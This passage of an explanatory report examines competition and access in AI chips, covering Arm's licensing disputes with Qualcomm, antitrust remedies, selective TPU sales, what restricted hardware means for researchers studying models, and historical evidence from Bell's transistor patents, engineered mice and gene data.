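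In terms of the worked example, Arm used to lose almost no sales by licensing. Now a licensee's data-centre chip can take sales from Arm's own. This gives Arm a new reason to favour itself, but it does not prove that Arm has done so. Arm says it expanded at its customers' request. Google and Amazon, which design Arm-based CPUs, welcomed the move, as did the rival chipmaker AMD.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating whether Arm is trying to monopolise parts of the chip market illegally. Bloomberg reported the inquiry on 15 May 2026, and Bloomberg Law also published the story as *Arm Is Said to Face US Antitrust Probe Over Chip Technology* (2026). Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the FTC wanted to know whether Arm would refuse to license CPU designs, or lower their quality, as it developed its own chips. Earlier in the year, the FTC had told Arm to preserve its documents.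 The agency declined to comment, and its evidence is not public.

Much of the pressure on Arm comes from Qualcomm, the largest maker of smartphone processors. Qualcomm complained to the European Commission in 2024 that Arm was restricting licences and withholding technology. South Korean officials inspected Arm's offices in Seoul the following year. Arm calls the accusations baseless and says Qualcomm wants leverage in a commercial dispute.

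That dispute began after Qualcomm bought Nuvia, a start-up with its own Arm licences, in 2021. Arm sued in 2022, arguing that Nuvia's licences could not pass to a new owner without Arm's consent. Qualcomm replied that its own architecture licence covered Nuvia's designs. A Delaware judge dismissed the last of Arm's claims in September 2025, according to RCR Wireless News' *‘Full and final judgment’ reached in Qualcomm vs. Arm case* (2025). Arm has appealed. If Arm had won, it could have been able to renegotiate terms or block a start-up's designs when another company bought a start-up with an Arm licence.

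In a second case, Qualcomm alleged that Arm had withheld software patches and the verification kit that chip designers use to check that a custom processor follows Arm's instruction set. It also accused Arm of leaking a threat to terminate Qualcomm's architecture licence, which disrupted talks with Meta over a possible chip deal. In October 2026, a jury found that Arm had breached the licence and intentionally interfered with Qualcomm's relationship with Meta.

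The jury rejected four other claims and awarded Qualcomm $2. A much larger sum depends on whether the judge lets Qualcomm stop paying royalties for five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2*. Asianet Newsable's *Qualcomm, Arm Reportedly Head Back To Court With Billions In Potential Royalties* reports that Qualcomm provided 9% of Arm's revenue in the year to March 2026. The judge must also rule on whether Arm negotiated future licence terms in good faith.

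The verdict shows how an owner can weaken a licence without cancelling it. Qualcomm kept the legal right to design processors throughout the dispute, but a designer that cannot test its processor properly may have to delay the product. The verdict does not establish that Arm broke competition law, because a firm can breach a contract without harming competition in the wider market.

A dissatisfied licensee could move to an open instruction set such as RISC-V, which anyone may use without Arm's permission. Asianet Newsable's *ARM-QCOM Lawsuit* reports that large technology firms are increasingly evaluating open alternatives. But moving is slow because programmers have to adapt and retest software written for Arm. Tom's Hardware's *US FTC reportedly launches antitrust probe into Arm following its launch* reports that some analysts expect more than 90% of custom server processors to use Arm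 by 2029. If they are right, Arm's licensing terms will affect most companies that design their own CPUs for AI data centres.

### What can competition law order?

In the United States, owning valuable intellectual property and charging a high price for it are generally legal. The Legal 500's *Semiconductor Antitrust* (2026) says the legal risk rises when a powerful firm uses exclusivity, discriminatory access or similar terms to shut out rivals. It advises chip companies to take particular care when they reduce access to a critical technology or start competing with their own licensees. Arm has started competing with its licensees. Authorities have four main remedies, and which works best depends on the arrangement.

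**Merger review** can stop a deal before it takes effect. Nvidia abandoned its attempt to buy Arm in 2022 after the FTC sued to block it. Review works less well for a deal like Groq's, because US rules generally require advance notice of large purchases of shares or assets but not of non-exclusive licences. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, explains that the usual test in competition law is whether control of a company has changed hands. Investigators would have to argue that the licence and the hiring together worked as a merger.

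That argument has some legal basis. The senators cite a federal rule under which authorities disregard any device firms use to avoid notifying them of a deal and look instead at the deal's substance. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger law, also covers deals that never required notice. According to the National Law Review, the legal scholar David T. Wong argues that skilled staff and know-how can be assets under Section 7, even when the start-up remains legally independent.

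An effective penalty is harder to find. The fine for failing to notify was $53,088 a day in 2025. At that rate, a year-long violation would cost about $19 million, or roughly 0.1% of the $17 billion that Nvidia paid. A court could order Nvidia to give up its licence, but it could hardly order Ross and his colleagues to return to Groq.

**A duty to deal** requires an owner to supply a firm it has refused. US courts rarely impose one. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court confirmed that even a monopolist is usually free to choose its trading partners. There is a narrow exception, which has mainly applied to firms that end a profitable arrangement with a rival. In 2020, a federal appeals court held that Qualcomm had no duty under competition law to license its patents to rival chipmakers. European law imposes the duty more readily, but a firm demanding a licence normally has to show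 that the technology is indispensable.

An antitrust case against Google would be difficult in both the US and Europe. Google kept TPU hardware to itself for years, so it has no long history of sales to cut off, and Nvidia's success makes it hard to call the TPU indispensable. If Arm stopped licensing, a case against it would be easier to argue, because it has dealt with its licensees for decades and they cannot quickly replace its instruction set.

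**A non-discrimination order** lets the owner keep its terms but requires it to offer them equally. For Arm, this could mean giving licensees the same designs and test tools as its own chip team, at the same time. Authorities would need engineers to check this, because an owner can deliver incomplete files on time. An order would be even harder to apply to a firm that mostly uses its own chips, since it has no ordinary selling price for comparison.

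Governments can also impose conflicting requirements on a supplier. China's market regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking firm Mellanox in 2020 on condition that Nvidia supply Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms. US export rules later barred Nvidia from selling its best chips in China. In September 2025, the Chinese regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the conditions.

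**A compulsory licence** opens a technology to firms the owner has not chosen, usually for a reasonable fee but sometimes for nothing, as under much of the 1956 US decree that opened Bell's patents. The fee can take years to settle. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give competitors the information they needed to connect their servers to Windows, and in 2008 it fined the company €899 million for charging unreasonable prices for it. A patent licence alone would not give a new accelerator maker the design files, the compiler or a place in a foundry's production schedule. An order broad enough to include all of these would take more from the owner and might discourage it from investing in the next chip.

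None of these remedies is quick. Nvidia announced its Groq-based processor less than three months after the deal, and the Justice Department's inquiry was still open in September. Contract law may help an existing licensee sooner, but not a firm that never received a licence.

### Do selective TPU sales increase competition?

There is a good case that selling TPUs to only a few companies still increases competition. Until 2026, a company that wanted accelerators in its own data centre could not buy TPUs, so even a sale to five companies gives five buyers another option. According to the senators' letter, Nvidia's share of high-end data-centre GPUs is about 90%. That figure leaves out TPUs, which are not GPUs, so it understates the competition Nvidia faces. If regulators required Google to sell to everyone or to no one, it might choose no one, and Nvidia would lose a competitor in hardware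 sales.

However, the benefits may not reach everyone. Suppose a large laboratory plans to spend $10 billion on GPUs. With a credible TPU offer, it might persuade Nvidia to take off 10%, saving $1 billion. A university with $2 million to spend has no such offer and pays the full price. The university would benefit only if Nvidia lowered its general prices or had more chips left over. Selective sales can therefore increase competition between chipmakers while widening the gap between large and small AI developers.

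Nvidia's accounts do not yet show whether TPU sales have affected its prices. Its data-centre revenue rose from $115.2 billion to $193.7 billion in the year to January 2026, according to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). However, the year ended before Google delivered its first TPUs to outside data centres. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 75.0% to 71.1%. Nvidia attributed the fall to a change of product generation and to charges linked to US export restrictions, so it is not evidence of pressure from Google.

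Whether these sales harm competition could also depend on Google's contract terms, which it has not published. If Google lets its customers buy from Nvidia and rent out their TPUs, each sale adds to the choices available to other firms. A promise to buy only TPUs, or a ban on renting them to Google's competitors, would remove some of those choices.

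## Who can study or reproduce a system built on restricted hardware?

The simplest way to study an AI system is to send it questions and read the answers. Some researchers also run the model on their own machines, modify it, retrain it from scratch, or test the chips it runs on. To run or modify a model, they need its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Restricted hardware barely affects researchers who only send questions, but it can make testing the chips impossible.

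| Activity | What the researcher needs | Effect of restricted hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Query the model | An account with the developer | Almost none |
| Run its weights | The weights and enough accelerators of some kind | Raises the cost; rarely prevents it |
| Modify it | The weights, training software and more memory | Raises the cost, especially if the software suits only one chip |
| Retrain it | The data, the code and thousands of accelerators for weeks | Raises a cost that is already out of most researchers' reach |
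| Check claims about the chip | The chip itself and sometimes its design | Often prevents it |

Outsiders' ability to study a model often depends more on whether its developer publishes the weights than on who can get the chips. Google trains its Gemma models on TPUs but publishes their weights, so anyone with a suitable GPU can run them. OpenAI relies heavily on Nvidia GPUs, which many companies can buy, but keeps the weights of its main models secret. Researchers can therefore examine the inner workings of Gemma much more fully than those of OpenAI's main models, even though Gemma was trained on more restricted hardware.

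A model with published weights can still be too large for most researchers to run. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, which takes 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Modifying all the weights would take several times more memory, because the software has to store a correction for each weight along with the weight.

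### Moving a program to another chip

A researcher who cannot get one kind of chip may be able to use another if their program works on it. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) tested how often this is the case for three frameworks, PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. For each framework, they picked the 20 most used functions, then ranked all the functions by frequency of use and drew five at random from each tenth of the ranking. The random draw added rarely used functions that an unusual research idea might need. After exclusions and replacements, they had 63 to 65 functions per framework.

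Most of the tests came from the frameworks' own test suites, and each ran entirely on the chip being tested. The main comparison was between Nvidia's T4 GPU and a third-generation TPU. The table counts a function as a failure if any of its tests failed.

| Framework | Failures on the GPU | Failures on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Popular functions were no less likely to fail than rare ones. Among the 20 most-used PyTorch functions, 46% failed on the TPU. The most common cause of failure across the frameworks was that nobody had written a version of the function for that chip. The A100, a newer and much faster GPU than the T4, had almost the same failure rates.

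Every PyTorch function that ran on both chips took longer on the TPU, and 81% took more than ten times as long. One sorting function took 948 milliseconds instead of 0.16, about 6,000 times as long, while a standard image-processing function took only about 1.5 times as long. A whole model would not necessarily train ten times more slowly, because Mince and colleagues timed short, isolated functions, whereas a training run repeats the same work for weeks and can spread the startup time over many repetitions.

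The JAX results matter most to someone trying to reproduce a Google system on ordinary hardware, because Google's developers have long used JAX. Nearly all the JAX functions in the test worked on the GPU, so an outsider with Google's code could probably have run it without a TPU. It would have run more slowly, since 92% of the JAX functions were faster on the TPU. In 2023, PyTorch users who wanted to try Google's chips faced the greater obstacle.

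In December 2025, most developers still could not get the same performance from TPUs as from Nvidia's chips without significant extra engineering, according to Business Standard's *Google works to erode Nvidia's software advantage with Meta's help*. Google was already working on a remedy called TorchTPU. It was meant to let developers name "tpu" as the device in an existing PyTorch program without changing the program's core logic (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026, *TorchTPU*).

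Google released TorchTPU as open source in October 2026. Developers can now switch models in a widely used Hugging Face library to TPUs by changing one setting, and Google runs that library's tests on TPUs every night, according to Help Net Security's *Google open-sourced TorchTPU, so PyTorch on TPUs just got a lot easier* (2026). Developers can also run a program one operation at a time, which helps researchers find the step where something goes wrong. Meta says it uses TorchTPU for language models, advertising and recommendations in important production systems. Amazon announced similar open-source software for its Trainium chips a day before Google's release.

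Google reports that training the 8-billion-weight Qwen 3 model through TorchTPU used up to 52% of the chips' theoretical capacity. That suggests the extreme slowdowns of 2023 no longer affect common models, but rarely used functions may still be slow. Repeating the 2023 test with TorchTPU would show whether researchers with unusual designs have benefited as much as those who use Qwen.

Some code is still hard to move to TPUs. Researchers who need more speed often write kernels, small programs tuned to a particular chip. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, TPU kernels remain specific to TPUs even under TorchTPU, so a group with kernels written for Nvidia's chips would have to rewrite them. Google's TPU support for VeRL, a popular tool for modifying models by reinforcement learning (training by reward), was still a preview in October.

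### Why the same model can give different answers

The same program may produce slightly different results on two chips, because chips round numbers and can add them in different orders. TPUs commonly use a number format called bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. If a chip adds 1 to 256 in this format, the answer rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. If it adds the two ones first, it gets 258. Chips usually add long lists of numbers in a more precise format, which makes these rounding errors much smaller but does not remove them.

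Lost precision caused around a fifth of the TensorFlow and PyTorch failures on TPUs in the 2023 experiment. In a language model, a tiny numerical difference can change the next word when two candidates have almost equal scores. If the model produces a different word on each chip, the rest of the two answers may have little in common.

Rounding differences between chips hardly affect a researcher who wants a model's average score on 5,000 questions. They matter more to someone studying a fault that appears once in 10,000 answers. If the fault disappears on another chip, the researcher cannot easily tell whether the original report was wrong or the rounding was different. Retraining magnifies the problem because small differences build up over many steps and produce different final weights. A team that retrains a model on other hardware can hope for similar abilities but not an exact copy.

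### Checking the chip itself

Researchers can measure a rented chip's speed and check its results for errors, but they normally need physical access to the machine to measure its power use independently. Ruling out a hidden function in the chip's circuits would require the design files or the equipment to take the chip apart layer by layer.

A chip can be easy to buy and still be poorly documented, so selling it widely does not solve this problem. Mince and colleagues could not fully explain the gaps they found, partly because CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, is not completely open. Researchers cannot see everything that happens inside either Nvidia's GPUs or TPUs, though TPUs may be harder to obtain.

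Without independent tests, outsiders have to rely on figures from companies with a stake in the results. Inferact, a start-up that helped Google build TPU software, reported that 16 TPUs produced more than 700 tokens (short pieces of text) a second for one user of Kimi K3. According to Tom's Hardware, it compared this with a published figure of 452 for 16 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. But Inferact had tuned its own setup for speed, which may explain some of the difference.

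InferenceX, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, provides an outside check and includes preview results for Google's seventh-generation TPU. SemiAnalysis obtained those results with TorchTPU while the software was in private beta. Other researchers can now repeat such a test more easily, but only if they can rent the chips.

Researchers also need permission to publish what they find. If a contract stops a university group from reporting a fault in Aldine's Plover chip, other groups that use the chip may have to find the fault for themselves. Such a ban does more harm when few people can get the chip, because fewer independent users may be free to report the problem.

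### What would it cost to retrain a large model?

Training cost depends mainly on the number of arithmetic operations. Take a run of 10^25 operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Suppose each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, around 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100:

10^25 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^10 chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours.

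At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $21 million. Each $1 change in the hourly price would change the total by about $7 million. Rental prices vary with the chip, the region and the length of the contract, and large customers often negotiate their own rates.

Older chips may not be a cheap way around this. Manning's *Appendix C. Using Google Cloud TPUs* prices a unit of four fourth-generation TPUs at about $13 an hour, or $3.25 per chip. Each chip has a peak speed of 2.75×10^14 operations a second. At half that speed, the same run would take about 20 million chip-hours and cost roughly $66 million.

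These sums cover only one successful run. A team would also pay for staff, data, trial experiments and failed attempts, and the largest current models take far more compute. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* that the training compute of notable AI models has doubled roughly every five months. At that rate, it grows 64-fold in two and a half years, which would turn a $21 million run into a $1.3 billion one if the price per operation stayed the same.

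### How much compute do academics have?

A typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing, according to a 2024 survey that Allen and Taufer cite. Four GPUs at the speed assumed above would need almost 200 years to finish the run. They are enough to study small models and modify some medium-sized ones. In 2024, industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models, and Epoch AI identified none from academia.

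A $21 million run would cost more than most leading US universities spend on all their computing research in a year. Allen and Taufer compared 146 universities with the highest level of research activity. Median annual spending was $6.1 million in states that qualify for a federal programme to strengthen their research, and $14.9 million in the others. In a survey of departments that award doctorates, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million between the two most recent years, while spending near the bottom hardly changed.

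Researchers were worried about the gap between industry and academia well before Google sold TPUs to outsiders. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) cites work going back to 2019, including a 2024 paper by Besiroglu and colleagues, on this gap and on the growing difficulty of reproducing compute-intensive experiments.

It is less clear how far a lack of compute holds back good research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers using more compute tended to receive more citations. The 2026 study of papers from leading language processing conferences concluded that extra compute did not guarantee greater impact. Both findings can be true, since well-funded groups may differ from others in much more than hardware. Neither result helps a researcher whose question requires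 a large training run, and citation counts leave out experiments that people never attempted.

### How outsiders get access

Google lends TPUs to researchers for free from a pool of more than 1,000 devices. Participants must share their results publicly, for example in papers or open-source code, according to Google's *TPU Research Cloud*. They must also give Google detailed feedback and follow its AI principles. The publication requirement should help others reproduce the work. However, Google chooses the participants, so even a researcher looking for flaws in TPUs needs Google's approval to use the free ones.

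Google's *FAQ* for the programme says that the loans are temporary and that participants pay for the storage and ordinary computers they need alongside the TPUs. An unofficial guide, awesomeskills.dev's *TRC TPU all-in-one (AI-delegated edition)*, says that a loan usually lasts 30 days and that Google can take back some of the chips at any time. At the speed assumed above, a team would need more than 9,600 chips to complete the 10^25 run in 30 days. The programme is much better suited to small models and experiments on existing ones.

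Small extra charges can also keep people out. An undergraduate in Bangladesh wrote in *Student researcher blocked*, a post on Google's developer forum, that Google had granted them TPUs to study the inner workings of Gemma 2. Without an international credit card, the student could not pass the billing check needed to start the machines.

Google also gives researchers cloud credits. The University of British Columbia's *Google Cloud Platform* lists awards of up to $5,000, enough to rent one chip for about ten weeks at $3 an hour. In Europe, up to 200 scientists chosen by the European Commission will share $3 million in credits, an average of $15,000 each, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European researchers access to frontier AI models*. They also get access to Google's scientific models, such as AlphaFold 3. The $3 million would pay for about a seventh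 of the 10^25 run.

The main US public programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Allen and Taufer report that the National Science Foundation (NSF) began it as a pilot in January 2024 and that it supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that more than 25 private partners have taken part, but that Congress has not given the programme permanent status.

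In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR. According to UC San Diego's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (2026), the centre will coordinate the organisations that provide computing, build a national portal and support users. The award does not buy a large new stock of accelerators, so researchers will still depend on what those public and private providers contribute. Hardware owners and cloud companies will therefore keep some influence over which chips academics can use.

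NSF is also offering $100 million for up to ten regional AI hubs. The money will go mainly to coordination, training and staff, while states, universities, companies and donors pool resources for the machines. Even free public computing tends to go to well-equipped universities. Researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up 71% of the users of NSF's shared national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used about three quarters of the computing time, according to Allen and Taufer.

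European governments have built large machines of their own. JUPITER, a public supercomputer that opened in Germany in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips and could in principle complete the 10^25 run in about 12 days. But researchers compete for time on such machines, and giving one team all of JUPITER for 12 days would mean turning away the climate scientists, physicists and others who also want to use it.

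### Is the limit licensing or money?

Most universities could not afford a large retraining project even if licensing were no obstacle. With a free licence to the TPU design, a university would still have to pay a foundry to make the chips. If Google sold TPUs to everyone, most universities still could not afford the thousands they would need.

An organisation with $21 million to spend can usually rent Nvidia's chips, so it doesn't need access to a restricted design. The restriction may still raise its costs. If TPUs did the same work for a third less, a team with access to them would pay $14 million. The $7 million difference is a disadvantage, but it is much smaller than the gap between either price and an ordinary research grant.

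Allocation is a separate obstacle because large customers reserve much of the capacity in advance. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* reports that even Google's own researchers have had to queue. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that researchers need many chips to test new ideas at a large enough scale. When supply is this tight, a hardware owner's choice of customers directly affects research, whether or not the owner licenses the design.

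If the developer keeps its training data and code secret, outsiders can't reproduce the model even with enough money and chips. They could train a model of the same size, but they would be testing their own guesses about how the developer built the original. A hardware licence matters most to researchers who want to examine a chip's design, and to those who need a particular chip to repeat a result exactly.

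### When the model is part of the chip

Chips from the Toronto start-up Taalas leave researchers with fewer ways around a restriction. Taalas builds a model's weights into the chip's circuits at the factory, whereas an ordinary accelerator loads them from memory and can replace them with another model's in minutes. AMD agreed to buy the company in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026).

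Taalas starts with a nearly complete chip of about 100 layers and customises two of them for a particular model, CNA reports. TSMC needs around two months to make the finished version. Taalas's first chip, the HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Its rewritable memory holds the current conversation and any LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour). A larger change requires a new chip, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026).

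The HC1 does not stop anyone from studying Llama, because Meta publishes the weights and researchers can run or modify them on a GPU. Suppose instead that a developer, Aldine, wired a secret model into a chip and sold the chip to six companies. A buyer could send the model unlimited questions without Aldine seeing them, and could perhaps add an adapter, but could not move the model to another machine or retrain its built-in weights. The buyer also could not study the model's internal calculations unless Aldine had included a way to read the chip's intermediate results. More money would not help much unless the buyer paid specialists to take the chip apart and recover the weights from its circuits.

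Even so, such a chip might give outsiders more access than they would otherwise get. Aldine might sell a model in this form even if it would never publish the weights, because a wired model is hard to copy. The built-in weights also cannot change, so a researcher who owned the chip could test the same model again five years later, whereas a developer can update or withdraw a model it offers through the cloud.

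This problem is still mostly hypothetical. Taalas planned a second generation of chips for the largest models by winter 2026, according to Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained*. Developers replace their leading models every few months, so a chip that takes two months to make could soon be out of date. Cost may be less of an obstacle. Developing a chip for a large model costs about a hundredth as much as training the model, according to the Swedish trade publication Elektroniktidningen's *Hårdkodad AI med galen prestanda*.

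Outsiders also have trouble checking what these chips can do. Taalas claims that the HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens a second for each user. Nexithon Technologies puts this at roughly 48 times the speed of Nvidia's GPUs, while AI Central's *Hardwired* puts it at 74 times the speed of one GPU, the H200. In March 2026, AI Central noted that nobody had published an independent test. Taalas offers a public chatbot, so anyone can time its answers, but they would need a card and a power meter to check the claim that a card uses about 200 watts.

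A buyer might also want to confirm that the chip contains the model the seller named. With Llama, researchers can run the published weights on a GPU and compare the answers with the chip's, allowing for small rounding differences. For a secret model, they would have no independent copy to use for comparison.

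## What happened elsewhere when research tools were licensed narrowly or opened up?

Google's sales of TPUs to outsiders are too recent to show how wider access to the chips affects research. But economists have measured what happened when an owner or a government suddenly opened an older tool that few people could use freely before. These natural experiments left some patents, mice or genes open and similar ones restricted.

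Most of the studies compare tools whose licensing terms changed with similar tools whose terms did not, before and after the change. Suppose 100 patents go from 10 to 15 citations a year from later patents after being opened up, while 100 similar patents on unchanged terms go from 10 to 12. The estimated effect is 3 extra citations a year, because the other 2 would probably have come anyway. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the two groups match. Citations are also an imperfect measure of later invention, since patent examiners add some of them and a citation does not show how useful the new invention is.

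### Bell's transistor licences

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, built the first working transistor in 1947. Transistors switch and amplify electric current, and a modern chip contains billions of them. In 1952 AT&T began licensing its transistor patents to other companies on standard terms. Licensees paid $25,000 in advance (about $245,000 in today's money) towards later royalties. AT&T was fighting an antitrust suit and did not want high prices to draw attention to its market power, according to *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021). Some of its engineers also hoped to learn from other firms' improvements.

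Bell also taught companies how to use the patents. In April 1952, more than 100 people from almost 40 companies attended a nine-day course on how transistors work and how to make them. Over 30 companies then took licences. Bell published the course material in books that became known as "Ma Bell's cookbook".

Nagler and colleagues matched 72 of Bell's patents with other firms' patents from the same year and technical class, with the same number of earlier citations. After 1952, the Bell patents gained extra citations equal to about 135% of the comparison group's average. Measured in the same way, citations from companies that had sent staff to Bell's courses rose by 612%, and those from everyone else by 99%. The companies that attended may already have been more interested in transistors, because they had chosen to come or Bell had chosen them. Because few companies attended, about two thirds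 of the extra citations came from firms that had not.

Access seems to have mattered more than price. Bell's royalties on these patents fell to zero in 1956, but citations did not rise further.

The transistor was such an unusual invention that a fair comparison is hard to find, so Nagler and colleagues also compared how often different industries cited the same Bell patents. They again found a large increase outside telecommunications. However, their group of "transistor patents" includes earlier work by the same researchers, and the average patent in the matched group dates from about 1941, well before the transistor existed. The study also cannot fully separate the effect of the licences from that of the training, or show whether the inventions that followed would have appeared anyway a few years later.

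### The 1956 decree

The antitrust suit ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Bell had to license its 7,820 existing patents for free and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. It could still charge reasonable royalties on later patents.

Other companies' citations to Bell's patents rose by 17% between 1955 and 1960, or about two more a year for every 100 patents. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) estimated this in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* by comparing 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 matched patents from other owners. Citations from individual inventors and young, small companies rose by 32%, compared with 6% for the rest. Before the decree, Bell had preferred to exchange licences with firms that had their own patents to offer, which put newcomers at a disadvantage.

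General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse already exchanged patents with Bell, and the decree excluded them from the free licences. These three and another company with a similar arrangement did not cite Bell's patents any more after the decree than before. A general surge of interest in Bell's fields would probably have increased their citations too.

The decree failed in telecommunications, the industry it was meant to open. Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in follow-on invention there, either in the earlier version of their paper or in the one published in 2020. Bell's telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer, Western Electric, and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so rivals who could use Bell's patents for free had almost nobody to sell to.

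The free patents may not explain all the growth outside telecommunications. The decree also assured newcomers that Bell would never enter their industries, which could have encouraged them to invest even if they had owed royalties.

### Mice that scientists could not freely share

The chemical company DuPont controlled Cre-lox, which medical researchers used to alter a gene in chosen tissues of a mouse, and the OncoMouse, which is genetically engineered to be prone to cancer. DuPont's terms applied even to mice that other people had made. According to The Scientist's *Ongoing Battle Over Transgenic Mice*, a scientist named Rajewsky had never thought of patenting his mouse, but each time a colleague asked for one, he had to complete a DuPont form that restricted how he could share it.

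In August 1998, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) agreed with DuPont that scientists employed or funded by NIH could use Cre-lox. A separate agreement allowed the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit institution in Maine, to breed and distribute the mice, as Russo reported in *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements*. A similar deal on the OncoMouse in 1999 opened the technology to NIH-supported research but preserved DuPont's income from commercial uses, according to NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement*.

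In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) linked each type of engineered mouse to particular scientific papers and compared later research on mice covered by the agreements with later research on other engineered mice. They found a significant rise in follow-on research, mostly because scientists explored a wider range of topics. More new researchers also entered the field, and scientists did not create fewer new mice.

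Of these studies, the one by Murray and colleagues provides the most evidence on who gets to do research. A count of papers alone would treat 20 more studies of one tumour by the same ten laboratories as equal to 20 studies of different diseases by newcomers. Murray and colleagues could distinguish the two, and the increase they found looked more like the second.

It is hard to tell which part of the change mattered most, because the agreements eased permission, paperwork and supply at about the same time. The opening was also incomplete. According to *Managing Innovation*, a legal article on the case, DuPont was still in dispute with the University of California over OncoMouse terms in 2003, and NIH took the university's side. If such disputes held other universities back, opening access without them might have had a larger effect.

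### Gene data and gene patents

Two studies of human genes reached results that at first seem to conflict. Around 2000, the private company Celera and the public Human Genome Project were both sequencing human DNA. They used different approaches, so each sequenced some genes before the other, as NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* explains. Celera sold access to its data under contracts that restricted how users could use it. The restrictions on each gene lasted up to two years and ended when the public project also sequenced it.

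Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared Celera's genes with genes that had always been public. Celera's restrictions reduced later scientific research and product development by around 20 to 30%, and the gap persisted after the data became free. The main weakness of this comparison is that Celera's genes might have been less promising from the start. Williams found a similar reduction in several versions of the analysis, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

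Patents on genes appear to have done much less harm. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) found that gene patents had, on average, no quantitatively important effect on later research or commercial investment. Because companies had tended to patent genes that were already more valuable, they compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones.

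They also used differences between patent examiners, as Ouellette (2015) notes in *Sampat & Williams on the Effect of Gene Patents on Follow-on Innovation*. Suppose one examiner grants 80 of every 100 applications and another grants 60. If applicants cannot choose their examiner, the genes that reach each examiner should be about equally valuable. Any later difference in research between the two sets of genes probably comes from the extra patents.

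This study has an advantage over the Bell studies because it measured later research and investment directly. Earlier work mostly relied on intermediate measures such as citations, according to Digitopoly's *Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?* (2014). But an average effect near zero doesn't rule out serious obstruction on a few important genes.

### German patents in American hands

During the First World War, the US Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which allowed American firms to use German-owned patents without the owners' consent. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, studied nearly 130,000 chemical inventions and compared fields affected by the licensing with unaffected fields. Compulsory licensing increased American invention by 20%.

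The war also cut American companies off from German chemicals, which gave them a strong reason to develop their own. If the shortages were worst in the fields where the government licensed patents, some of the 20% may be due to the shortages.

### Why do the results differ?

The owners in these cases controlled different things, and outsiders needed more than permission to make use of what they received.

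| Case | What the owner restricted | What else outsiders needed | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor licences, 1952 | Use of patents | Manufacturing skill, which Bell helped to teach | Citations up about 135% after opening |
| Bell decree, 1956 | Use of patents | Customers, whom Bell controlled in telecommunications | Citations up 17%, with no rise in telecommunications |
| Engineered mice | Use and sharing of mice | Live animals, which the Jackson Laboratory could supply | More new researchers and more varied research |
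| Celera | Use of data | An ordinary laboratory | Research and products down 20–30% under restriction |
| Gene patents | Commercial use of genes | An ordinary laboratory | No important average effect |
| German patents | Use of patents | Chemical plants and know-how | US invention up 20% after opening |

The contrast between Celera and the gene patents suggests that a contract can obstruct research more than a patent does. Anyone can read a patent, and a university scientist who uses the invention in an experiment may never hear from the owner. But Celera's customers had to accept its terms before they could use the data, just as Rajewsky's colleagues could not get a mouse until he had completed DuPont's form. This explanation is plausible, but neither gene study tested it directly, since the two studies covered different sets of genes.

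The effect of opening patents also depends on how important they are. Galasso and Schankerman, cited by Watzinger and colleagues, found that citations to a patent rise by 50% on average after a court cancels it, about three times the effect of the Bell decree. People rarely pay for a lawsuit over a patent unless it blocks something they want to do, whereas the decree opened thousands of Bell patents whether or not anyone wanted to use them.

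### How far does this apply to AI accelerators?

If Aldine stopped enforcing its patents on the Plover accelerator, a start-up called Corran would no longer have to fear a lawsuit, but it would still have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars designing a chip. The advance payment on Bell's transistor licence was roughly a thousandth of that in today's money. A cheap patent licence therefore removes a much smaller part of the total cost than it did in 1952.

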